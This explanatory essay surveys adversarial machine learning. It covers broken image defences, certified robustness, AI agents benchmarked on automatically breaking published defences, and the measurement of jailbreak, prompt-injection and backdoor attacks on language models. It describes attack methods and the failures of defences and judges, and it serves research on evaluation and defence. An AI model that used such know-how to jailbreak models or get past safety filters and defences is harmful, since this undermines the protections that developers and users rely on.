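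Reviewers could have caught some of this by reading the paper. Diallo and Patras reported about 93% accuracy on images whose pixel values an attacker could change by up to 0.5. When values run from 0 to 1, that limit lets an attacker turn every picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing. They also reported that the defence was more accurate on speech recordings under one attack (95.68%) than under no attack (83.57%). When Carlini gave the language model GPT-4 a screenshot of the paper and the 2019 guidelines on evaluating robustness, and pointed it to the relevant passages, it identified both problems.

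Diallo and Patras replied that nobody should use language models to judge research papers. They argued that Sabre filters more strongly when there is more noise, so an attacked recording might end up cleaner than the original. They accepted that the limit of 0.5 makes robustness impossible in theory, but said an attack might still fail to find the necessary changes. This last reply is hard to accept, because an attacker can paint a picture grey without any search. They had also taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks, and regarded designing an attack against Sabre itself as future work.

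### The same mistake with language models

Defences for language models have gone through the same cycle. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

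The developers had usually tested their defences against a fixed list of old attacks or a standard attack program with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues judged this worse than the testing researchers did for image classifiers ten years earlier, although language models are also harder to test. The tests by Nasr and colleagues show that the original figures did not indicate how the defences would perform in the worst case. They don't show how much work a real attacker would need, because the researchers deliberately assumed plenty of computing power.

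### The plateau on CIFAR-10

Carlini argued in the 2024 talk that progress has been slow even if the field is judged by its best defences rather than its broken ones. The best accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images had plateaued. If the trend up to 2020 had continued, it would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk. Carlini concluded that researchers had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made "very limited progress on this one small problem".

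The figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same attacks on every model. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8/255. These are some of the entries that led the leaderboard when they appeared, with each model's accuracy under the strongest known attack on it.

| Entry | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, ICLR 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
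| NeurIPS 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| BMVC 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| ICML 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best score rose by about 22 points between Mądry's network and October 2020, and by about 8 points over the next four years. "Plateau" is therefore a little strong for those four years, but it has been accurate since. In April 2026 the 2024 network still led the list, which had no newer entries. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, also ranks the 2024 network first.

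*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey from July 2026, names a different leader, which scored 75.28% against the leaderboard's standard attacks. A stronger attack using BPDA reduced the model's score to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it second. The leaderboard doesn't show whether researchers spent the last two years trying and failing to beat 73.71% or stopped submitting models.

The researchers who set the record also tried to explain why progress had slowed. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on between 5 million and 100 million computer-generated images and fitted a formula to the results. For a given quality of training images, the loss under attack is

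L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the data. As the network and the training set grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. Even with perfect training images, they estimated, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%.

They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. People also got only about 90% of attacked images right, because the attack had changed the rest so much that their original labels no longer fitted. One picture of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse to them. The study was small, but it suggests that a perfect score on this benchmark would be meaningless and that the real gap is between 74% and about 90%.

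Scale alone cannot realistically close that gap. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their record network. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, roughly a billion times as many, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. Better training methods might need less computation, but nobody has found them yet.

### Stopping or stricter review

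In his 2020 post, Carlini wrote "I believe in this research direction" directly after describing thirteen broken defences. He blamed the failures on how researchers test and review defences. Testing is difficult, especially for people with no background in security. Each of the latest machine-learning conferences had received between 50 and 100 papers on defences, more than the few qualified reviewers could handle, so some bad papers got through by luck. Researchers also had little reason to look for flaws in their own defences, because breaking one after six months of work would leave them with nothing to publish.

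Carlini also thought that reviewers encouraged exaggeration. They tended to reject papers that claimed a modest gain against a restricted attacker and to accept papers that claimed excellent results against every attacker, although the claims of excellent results were nearly always wrong.

The broken defences had been badly tested, so their failure is little reason to think a good defence is impossible or to give up looking for one. Adversarial training held up under the same tests. After years of stronger attacks, RobustBench still lists a network by Mądry and colleagues at 44% accuracy under attack, close to the 46% they originally reported.

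Researchers also learned how to test defences. In 2017 readers had no good way to compare two defences, but now there are written guidelines, a list of warning signs and a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, three that use the gradient in different ways and one that doesn't use it, and needs no tuning by the user. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which is mainly about privacy, still relies on both AutoAttack and the 2019 guidelines.

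A standard test can be misleading because researchers can adjust a defence until it passes. *RobustBench* therefore welcomes outside tests of the models on its leaderboard with adaptive attacks. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the leaderboard's k-Winners-Take-All model to 18.50%, and repeated runs of two of AutoAttack's component attacks reduced it to 7.40%.

Researchers have been asking for stricter review since at least 2018, but written advice evidently isn't enough. The Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted Sabre five years after the guidelines were published, and it had accepted another defence with a flawed evaluation the year before. For review to be strict enough, a conference would have to require someone to run a serious attack on every defence before accepting it, and experts don't have the time.

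Stricter review would remove false claims, but it also wouldn't raise the best valid score on CIFAR-10, which is about 74%. This plateau is therefore a better argument for stopping than the broken defences are, but it is specifically an argument against adding more data and computing power to gain another point on this benchmark. It is weaker evidence about new training methods, or about the kind of imperfect defences for narrower threat models that Carlini wanted reviewers to accept.

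### When AI agents do the breaking

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues stressed that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Five years later, two of them helped to build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures how far AI agents can automate such attacks. The team began with nearly all the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years, and narrowed these to 211 that described clearly different defences and came with code. Most of the code no longer ran, usually because it needed outdated software. The team got the defences from 46 papers working, which gave them 51 implementations, and added 24 published defences that had been rewritten for a Google training course to be easy to analyse.

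The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images that stay within the allowed limit. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls to less than half of what it was on the unaltered images. Carlini and colleagues split the job into four steps, much as a human attacker would:

1. Get the defence to run, so that an image goes in and a probability for each category comes out.
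2. Make every part of it differentiable, so that there is a gradient to follow.
3. Take one step along the gradient and check that it does some damage.
4. Repeat with many small steps.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) first tried general-purpose coding agents, which broke none of the defences. An agent built around the four steps did better. The version they published at the ICML conference in July 2025 added stronger models.

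| Agent | Training-course defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

These models are well over a year old and agents have improved greatly since, so the scores are better read as a minimum for what agents can do today. Some of the 51 research defences may also be so robust that no attack could halve their accuracy, in which case even a perfect agent would score below 100%.

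Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form and made 22 of those differentiable. One step along the gradient worked on 13, and the full attack worked on 11. Half of its 40 failures came before any attack began, while it was still trying to get the defence's code to run. None of the models in the March 2025 version broke any of the 16 defences written for an early release of the software library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that release doesn't have. The agent never found the fix when the gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, as with Sabre.

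A conference could remove much of the first difficulty by requiring every submitted defence to come with working code in a standard form. The agents in the March 2025 version cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so checking 100 submissions would cost only $374 at the higher price.

When an agent breaks a defence, anyone can confirm it by measuring how much the images were altered and counting how many the model mislabels. The same check would catch mistakes that human attackers make. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) cut one defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. Some of them had to correct an earlier report, in which a bug had made the perturbations ten times larger than the limit.

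An agent's failure to break a defence is much weaker evidence than a success. Imagine that 90 of 100 submitted defences don't work, and that the agent breaks 37% of those 90 and none of the sound ones. It would break 33 and let 67 through, 57 of them bad. If it broke 87% of the bad ones, only 22 defences would get through, but 12 of those would still be bad. A reviewer could therefore use such an agent to reject papers but not to certify them. Inventors could also run the agent themselves and adjust a defence until it passed, as they can with AutoAttack, and some would do so by making the gradient harder to use. Unless a defence came with a proof, someone would still have to attack it by hand after it passed.

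This leaves little reason to publish a paper that breaks one defence with known methods. Carlini and colleagues noted that even before agents could do the work, researchers typically didn't regard breaking a single defence as a contribution. Published attack papers usually broke eight or more defences and identified a new kind of failure. A single break was still useful as a warning to readers, as with Sabre, but if a reviewer can get the same result for a few dollars before publication, the false claim can be corrected before anyone relies on it.

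A paper on a defence that the agents could not break would still be useful, particularly if it explained what they had missed and gave later agents a method to use. Agents may soon develop new methods too. In *Claudini* (2026), they mostly recombined known ideas, but the resulting attack algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones on jailbreak and prompt-injection benchmarks.

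## The defence of certified robustness

A certified defence comes with a proof, so nobody has to attack it to find out whether it works. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, asked whether researchers should keep developing such defences. Unsurprisingly, they answered yes, since six of the eight authors worked at Carnegie Mellon University and several had built certified defences. But they admitted that the practical impact of the research was unclear. Attackers could still fool models, companies deployed the models anyway, and few used certified defences. They argued that robustness is worth studying, that researchers should limit the attacker to small changes, and that researchers should want proofs even when they can run tests.

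### Why study robustness at all

A model is usually one part of a larger system, so making it robust might not make the system safer. Models might also become robust without special effort as they get larger and are trained on more data.

Mangal and colleagues first point to demonstrations of real weaknesses, such as patterned glasses that fool face recognition and web content that gets advertisements past an ad-blocker. Researchers staged these demonstrations, so they don't show that criminals would attempt such attacks.

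A better argument doesn't assume there is an attacker. Imagine a classifier that labels a cat "dog" because the picture contains a tennis ball, as many of its training photographs of dogs did. It may do well on most pictures, but for the wrong reason. A model that changes its answer because of a meaningless pattern of tiny changes to the picture has a similar fault. So a model has to be robust to decide for the right reasons, but robustness isn't enough, because the tennis-ball classifier might ignore every small change to a picture and still rely on the ball.

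On scale, they reply that more ordinary data need not help, because adversarial examples almost never appear in it, and that the largest models of 2023 were still vulnerable to them. The language-model defences that failed in 2025 suggest that scale had not solved the problem by then either.

They have less evidence about whole systems. In safety proofs for machines that steer by camera, a more accurate vision model gives a stronger guarantee for the whole machine. Models trained to be robust also tended to be more accurate on inputs where small changes didn't affect their answer. This is a good reason to check how stable an answer is before acting on it, but only indirect evidence that a more robust model makes the machine safer.

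### Why limit the attacker to small changes

According to the 2018 critique, real attackers don't limit themselves to small changes. Mangal and colleagues add that the usual threat model gives attackers too much power by letting them set every pixel separately, which requires complete control of the input.

Supporters of certified robustness defend the limit on allowed changes as a minimum requirement. They also consider it necessary, because a proof needs an exact definition of the allowed changes and nobody has one for "still looks like a cat". Using a second model to judge whether two pictures look alike wouldn't solve this, since an attacker could fool both models at once.

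The methods also extend to other kinds of change. Rotating a photograph alters most of its pixels, but a single number, the angle, describes the rotation. Researchers can put a limit on the angle and prove that no rotation within that limit changes the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, describes a certificate for text that covers a number of edits to the words.

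This is a convincing reason to start with small changes, but it doesn't answer the complaint about security. A proof of robustness to rotation doesn't cover a mask, and the developer still has to know in advance what attackers will do. Researchers also disagree about whether resistance to small changes helps against other changes. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which it did, while the 2018 critique reported that the benefit did not seem to carry over.

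### Why seek proofs when tests exist

Proofs of robustness require a lot of computation. Deciding exactly whether a network is robust around a given input is NP-complete, and the running time of known methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Mangal and colleagues mention tools that took up to five minutes per case on a small network and still settled only about 80% of cases.

Tests need less computation, but a better attack can only lower the accuracy they measure. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within a set limit would alter the label. No future attack within that limit can push the model's accuracy on the test images below the certified figure, so new attacks can't break this defence as they broke earlier ones. A system can also compute a certificate for each new input and refuse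 to answer, or call a human, when it can't get one. Mangal and colleagues note that an attacker could exploit this by causing refusals.

Mangal and colleagues disagree with the many researchers who believe that robustness unavoidably reduces accuracy. Suppose that pictures with different correct labels are always at least 2ε apart. A classifier could then give every point within ε of a real picture that picture's label, and it would be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. They cite a proof that some such classifier is also easy to certify.

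As they acknowledge, this shows that a good classifier exists, not that anyone can train one. The argument also assumes that a change within the limit never alters the correct label. But Bartoldson and colleagues found CIFAR-10 pictures, including the horse, that people no longer recognised after an attack within the usual limit of 8/255 per colour value.

### How randomised smoothing works

Randomised smoothing, in which a classifier votes on many noisy copies of an image, does not require analysing the network. The proof by Cohen and colleagues is easiest to follow with only two possible answers, "cat" and "not cat". Suppose "cat" gets a share p of the votes on an image when the noise has standard deviation σ, and an attacker then changes the image by δ.

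The noisy copies form a cloud of points centred on the photograph, and the attacker's change moves the whole cloud a distance ‖δ‖ without altering its shape. The proof assumes only that the classifier labels a share p of the original cloud "cat", so it must hold for the worst classifier that does so. That classifier puts all its "not cat" points on the side towards which the cloud moves, and its boundary between "cat" and "not cat" is a flat surface at right angles to the move.

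Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its average, and Φ⁻¹ turns such a share back into z. Since a share p of the original cloud lies on the "cat" side, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the photograph. After the move, the share on the "cat" side is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is more than half, so "cat" still wins, as long as

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

This gives the earlier radius of 0.64 for σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. A change of size 0.3 would leave "cat" with at least 75% of the votes. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

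To estimate p, the program labels 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then labels another 100,000 to find a value that p almost certainly exceeds. If 90,000 of those are labelled "cat", that value is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks slightly, to 0.63. The chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1%. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, while an answer without a certificate took 0.15 seconds because 100 copies were usually enough to pick the winning label.

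### What a radius of 0.64 allows

Colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. Changing n values by t each produces a change of ℓ2 size t√n. An attacker who spreads a change of size 0.64 evenly over n values can therefore move each by 0.64 × 255/√n steps. A 224×224 colour picture has 150,528 values.

| Colour values changed | Change to each, in brightness steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 163 |
| 100 | 16 |
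| 10,000 | 1.6 |
| All 150,528 | 0.42 |

The guarantee is therefore small. It doesn't cover changing every value by a single step, which is a change of size 1.52. Athalye's guacamole picture, in which each of the 268,203 values was changed by up to two steps, could be as far as 4.1 from the original.

Still, a radius of 0.64 is much better than nothing. On one CIFAR-10 picture that Brau and colleagues examined, an ordinary network's answer changed within a distance of about 0.07. A certificate also covers every change within its radius.

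A larger radius requires more agreement among the votes or more noise. Even if all 100,000 copies got the same label, the program could certify a radius of only about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example. But more noise makes the pictures harder to recognise. The smoothed classifier that did best at radius 3 in 2019 used σ = 1 and labelled only 44% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly.

Within their limit, the 2019 certificates do what their supporters promise. Unlike many other defences, they cannot be refuted by a cleverer attack. But they offer almost no protection against someone who covers a stop sign or wears a mask.

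### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Smoothing has improved a lot since 2019, mainly because researchers now clean the noisy copies with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, before classifying them. The cleaned pictures sometimes differ from the originals in ways that mislead the classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for the noise that caused the most misleading differences and trained the classifier on the resulting pictures.

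The main alternative is to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant, which is the maximum rate at which its scores can change as the input changes. If that constant is L and the top score leads the next by M, no input change with an ℓ2 size below M/(L√2) can alter the answer. One run of the network gives both the answer and the certificate, with no sampling. Mangal and colleagues considered this the most promising approach, and two of them kept working on it. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to two billion weights.

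These are the ImageNet results for both methods.

| Method | Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 3.0 | 12% | 44% |
| Smoothing, 2025 | 0.5 | 74% | 79% |
| Smoothing, 2025 | 1.0 | 64% | 79% |
| Smoothing, 2025 | 3.0 | 29% | 68% |
| Lipschitz network, 2026 | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
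| Lipschitz network, 2026 | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 test pictures, so the 74% could be off by about nine points. Even so, the improvement since 2019 is far too large to be due to chance.

The last column matters as much as the one before it, because a classifier that gives every picture the same label can certify each of its correct answers at any radius (*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, 2026). The loss of ordinary accuracy is still considerable. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts from an unprotected classifier that is right on 88.6% of ImageNet pictures. Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 79%, almost ten points lower, though they used a smaller classifier from the same family, which may explain part of the gap.

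Lipschitz networks lose more accuracy. Training the 2026 design for radius 1.0 instead of 0.14 lowered its ordinary accuracy by 16 points. The trade-off may be avoidable in theory, but nobody has avoided it on ImageNet.

Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable where security is critical, because it has a 0.1% chance of giving a false certificate and needs thousands of runs per picture. The amount of computation is a serious drawback. The chance of error seems tolerable for a classifier that gets 21% of ordinary pictures wrong, unless attackers can resubmit a picture until they get a false certificate.

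Certified accuracy still seems to be improving, unlike scores on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which have stalled. On a 400-class part of ImageNet, making the Lipschitz network about 16 times larger raised its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. On CIFAR-10, the largest version classified 92.7% of unaltered pictures correctly and was certifiably correct on 55.8% at radius 0.42. The leaderboard's limit of 8/255 per value allows changes about four times as large as that radius, so the 55.8% isn't comparable with the leaderboard's 74%.

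### Certificates in use

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warned in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. A certificate shows that a model's answer is stable, not that it is correct, and even an input that someone has already attacked can have one.

Mangal and colleagues proved that an input with a certificate is not an adversarial example, but their proof assumes the attacker stayed within the certified limit, so it doesn't contradict this. Suppose a picture has a certified radius of 0.64. If an attacker made it by changing an original by 0.5, the original lies within the radius and the system must give it the same label, so the attack failed. If the attacker changed the original by 3, the picture may have a valid certificate for the wrong label. The system can't distinguish these cases because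 it doesn't have the original.

Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, so developers should keep certificates from the public. They argue that a system gets reliable information only when an input has no certificate.

A proof also depends on the program that computes it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, found three exploitable flaws in a certifier that Leino and others had published. One let someone who chose a model's starting weights make the program certify answers that weren't robust. Two of the three flaws were ordinary bugs. The third came from rounding in computer arithmetic, and Tobler and colleagues avoided it in a certifier whose code they proved correct. Such flaws are easier to fix permanently than those in a defence with no proof, but they show that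 a "certified" label on a downloaded model is not enough to establish that its answers are robust.

Practical use is still limited. Researchers have tried certificates on medical images and on software that detects network break-ins. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that its break-in detector withstood more attacks than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. But the attacks were designed against a different model, so stronger ones might narrow the gap. The prospects for language models are less clear. The standard attention layers in the transformers behind them have no Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no modified version that anyone has certified at radii comparable to those of image networks.

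Aviation may be a better fit. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the European and US regulators have asked in initial guidance for evidence that an AI system behaves stably in all the conditions it is meant for. Researchers have already proved ten safety properties of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, but they used exact methods, which *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) says become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. A limited guarantee is also worth more against faulty sensors than against criminals, who can search for errors just outside the certified radius.

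## The claim that work on language models is making no progress

Researchers who study small changes to images can at least measure how slowly their defences are improving, but those who study language models have no comparable measure. Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the field had moved on to problems that are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate before it had solved the simple ones. They warned that another decade of work might fail to produce meaningful progress. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr had spent years breaking image defences.

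The ICML conference published the paper in 2026 under a stronger title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (LLMs are large language models). Rando and colleagues also changed the abstract's warning that work in the field "may fail" to produce progress to "may be failing". The argument is largely the same in both versions. They still say that progress is hard to track, a weaker claim than the title, and they cite nothing later than early 2025. By the time of publication, Rando and Carlini had joined Anthropic, which sells language models and has to defend them against the attacks the paper discusses.

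### From 8/255 to "harmful"

Suppose someone claims to have fooled an image classifier f by turning an image x, with correct label y, into a new image x′. A program can check the claim with two tests:

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255 and f(x′) ≠ y.

Neither test works for a jailbreak, because there is no limit to check and nobody can write "harmful" as a formula.

According to Rando and colleagues, this causes problems at every stage of the research. Adversarial training and certificates both depend on knowing which inputs to cover. Developers of language models instead train them on known attacks or add filters, and can't calculate how well this protects against new attacks. Testers have to decide whether each answer is harmful and whether the defended model is still useful, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. Testers can measure an image classifier's usefulness by its accuracy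 on ordinary images, but people use a chatbot for thousands of different tasks.

Some researchers also give the attacker more power than before, by letting them retrain the language model or delete parts of it. Researchers studying image classifiers sometimes gave the attacker the weights but did not let them change the weights, because anyone who can retrain a classifier can trivially make it wrong about everything.

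Carlini pointed out in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that testing an image defence is fairly straightforward, because the tester only has to run gradient descent. The people who invented these defences often got even this easier test wrong.

### Jailbreaks and unlearning

Rando and colleagues support their argument with six case studies. In the one on jailbreaks, they describe how researchers first counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Most researchers now use another language model to judge the answer, but this leaves the problem of defining harm unsolved.

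It is also unclear what should count as an attack. If a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the user has learned nothing. Without agreed rules about such cases, two papers may report success rates for different things.

The paper's claim that human experts find stronger attacks than any program is starting to look outdated, because AI agents can now improve on existing attack algorithms. That doesn't prove the agents find stronger attacks than the best human experts do.

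Unlearning, which means making a trained model forget something, shows more clearly how a problem can lose its definition. It originally meant removing the influence of a single training example. Let A(D) be the model that results from training on a dataset D, and let U be the unlearning procedure. Training involves some chance, so the requirement is that

U(A(D), x) has the same probability distribution as A(D without x).

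Nobody should be able to tell the resulting model from one trained without x. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data meets this standard exactly, and a tester can check other methods by trying to detect whether x was in the training data.

Developers of language models want to remove entire topics from them, such as knowledge of biological weapons or the contents of the Harry Potter books. Such a topic is spread across many training examples. A model that never saw the novels could still learn their plots from reviews and fan discussions. Knowledge of biological weapons overlaps with ordinary biology and virology, which the developer wants to keep. Training a second model without the topic, for comparison, would be extremely expensive. The attacker may have the weights, and a model that can't produce a piece of information may still contain it.

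These difficulties are real, but they arose because researchers began working on a different problem. Researchers can still delete a single example from a small classifier as well as they ever could.

The other four case studies follow a similar pattern.

| Area | What it involves | What became harder |
|---|---|---|
| Models that resist retraining | Keeping a model harmless even if an attacker trains it further | Testers must search over changes to the weights, often a thousand times as many numbers as in an input |
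| Poisoning and backdoors | Planting training data that makes a model misbehave later | The goal is a vague behaviour instead of a wrong label, and training a clean model for comparison can cost millions of dollars |
| Prompt injection | Hiding instructions in material a model reads | Testers can often check success exactly, but only in realistic simulations that are expensive to build |
| Membership inference | Working out whether a text was in the training data | The web is full of near-copies, and companies rarely disclose their training data |

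### Language models as judges

A language model that judges answers can distort the results in several ways. It may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. An attack that confuses the model under test may also confuse the judge. A defence may filter answers with the same judge or a similar one, and so get a nearly perfect score without stopping anything the judge misses. Rando and colleagues add that people without expert knowledge also struggle to judge answers, for example to tell whether bomb instructions would work.

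Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judge affects an attack's reported success rate. They ran eight attacks on three fairly small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and judged the answers in three ways. These are the average success rates of three of the attacks.

| How they judged the answers | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
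|---|---|---|---|
| Success if the answer contains no refusal phrase | 96.0% | 66.0% | 62.0% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 62.7% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Language model following written criteria | 2.7% | 37.3% | 52.7% |

Attack A was the best of the eight attacks by the first two methods and the worst by the third. On one model, 31 of the 50 final answers to Attack A only restated the request, so the search for refusal phrases clearly overstated the attack's success. But no method was always the strictest, and Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels to show which was most accurate overall.

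*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), whose authors include Leo Schwinn, did collect human labels for 6,642 answers, all of which an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of them (22%) to be harmful. When four other automatic judges assessed a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, they were right little more than half the time. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes all gave the same wrong verdict.

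The four judges would do better on a full set of answers, because this selection left out nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. However, a benchmark counts the flagged answers as successes, so errors among them affect the reported rate. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms.

The disagreement is partly about what success means. The human labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave would never work. Nguyen and colleagues used written criteria that give higher scores to specific and convincing answers.

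Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, worked out how a judge's mistakes can make two equally safe models look different. Let α be the true success rate of an attack, t the share of real successes that the judge catches, and u the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. On average,

reported rate = t × α + u × (1 − α).

Suppose that half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and that the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, it catches 90% of real successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, so the reported success rate is 60%. For the second model, these figures are 76% and 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. The second model looks considerably safer, even though attacks succeed equally often against both.

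If researchers know t and u, they can undo the error:

α = (reported rate − u) / (t − u).

This gives 50% for both models. To use it, researchers have to compare the judge with human labels separately for each model and attack, which Chouldechova and colleagues say they rarely do. It also works badly with a poor judge. If a judge labels about 57% of an equal mix correctly, t − u is only 0.14, so an error of five points in the reported rate becomes an error of about 36 points in α, and people have to read the answers themselves.

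Errors can enter an evaluation even before the judging. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), which shares several authors with *A Coin Flip for Safety*, argues that bias and noise enter at various stages. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests about politics that a well-known benchmark treats as forbidden. Only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed, so a model that answered those two had done nothing wrong.

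### Unequal attempts and changing models

An attack success rate usually counts requests, not attempts, and a request counts as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt independently works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for a rival. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Huang's attack had 392 attempts at each request and the rival had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two reported figures don't show which attack works better.

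They also sent 160 requests, unaltered by any attack, to a model that an earlier benchmark had ranked among the safest, allowing 50 attempts at each. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best attack in that benchmark had scored 88%, although with a different judge. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts could reverse a ranking. One attack that had led another by 32 percentage points ended up 50 points behind.

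An experiment on a model that a company runs on its own servers may be impossible to repeat, even if it is carefully described. Companies update their models without saying so, and often block an attack soon after someone reports it. If the attack then fails, an outsider can't tell whether the original result was wrong, the model changed or the company added a filter. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out such models partly for this reason, and partly because companies often suspended accounts that submitted harmful requests for judging.

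Blocking a reported attack is the right thing to do for users, but it makes the next comparison unreliable, so better research habits alone won't solve the problem.

### Four alternative views

Rando and colleagues consider several ways they might be wrong. One is that the problems may look harder because researchers have finally turned to real ones. Researchers could have invented a language-model version of the 8/255 limit, such as allowing only small changes to a request, but they mostly chose not to. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for this kind of realism in 2018. Rando and colleagues hardly answer this objection, except to say later that a field that can't solve well-defined problems has little hope of solving vague ones. That isn't quite convincing, because a company can sometimes stop a real attacker by changing the system around the model, without making the model robust.

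Jailbreaks may also be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a classifier must output "guacamole" for guacamole and not for a cat, while a chatbot never has to explain how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues reply, in the best of their paper's answers, that the same knowledge can take many forms, some of which look harmless in isolation, so it is hard to define what a chatbot must never say or to check that it never says it. Some developers try to detect harmful behaviour from a model's internal activity, but similar detectors for images eventually failed, and researchers have already broken some of those for language models.

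Companies might also make failures rare enough by surrounding the model with filters and other safeguards. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but object that complicated, secret systems are hard to study and that secrecy has led to serious breaches in other areas of security. This objection is weak because it concerns what researchers can learn from the safeguards, not how well they work. A company could also use many layers of protection and still give outside testers full access to them.

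The last view is that newer models are harder to attack, and there is some evidence that deployed safeguards have improved. Rando and colleagues agree that this "might hold generally true", but suspect that the improvement is in average-case robustness. They say that worst-case robustness has barely improved, and that rare successes will matter more as models become more capable. A model that resists most attempts will frustrate many ordinary scammers, but a single success might be enough for someone seeking a biological weapon. However, if robustness is as hard to measure as Rando and colleagues say, it is unclear how they know that the worst case has barely improved.

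### Whether "no progress" follows

If nobody can measure robustness reliably, nobody can show whether it has improved. Most of the paper's evidence supports only the conclusion that improvement can't be shown, but its title would need evidence that there has been none.

Some evidence of failure doesn't depend on accurate success rates. One harmful answer, confirmed by an expert, proves that a model can be broken, however an automatic judge would have scored it. The tests by Nasr and colleagues are also strong evidence that the defences they broke didn't work as advertised. So Rando and colleagues have good evidence for their claim that most models still fail under determined attack.

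But under that standard, no improvement short of perfection counts. A model that takes a week to break fails just as a model that takes a minute does. Security engineers therefore usually ask how much effort an attack requires, a quantity they call the work factor.

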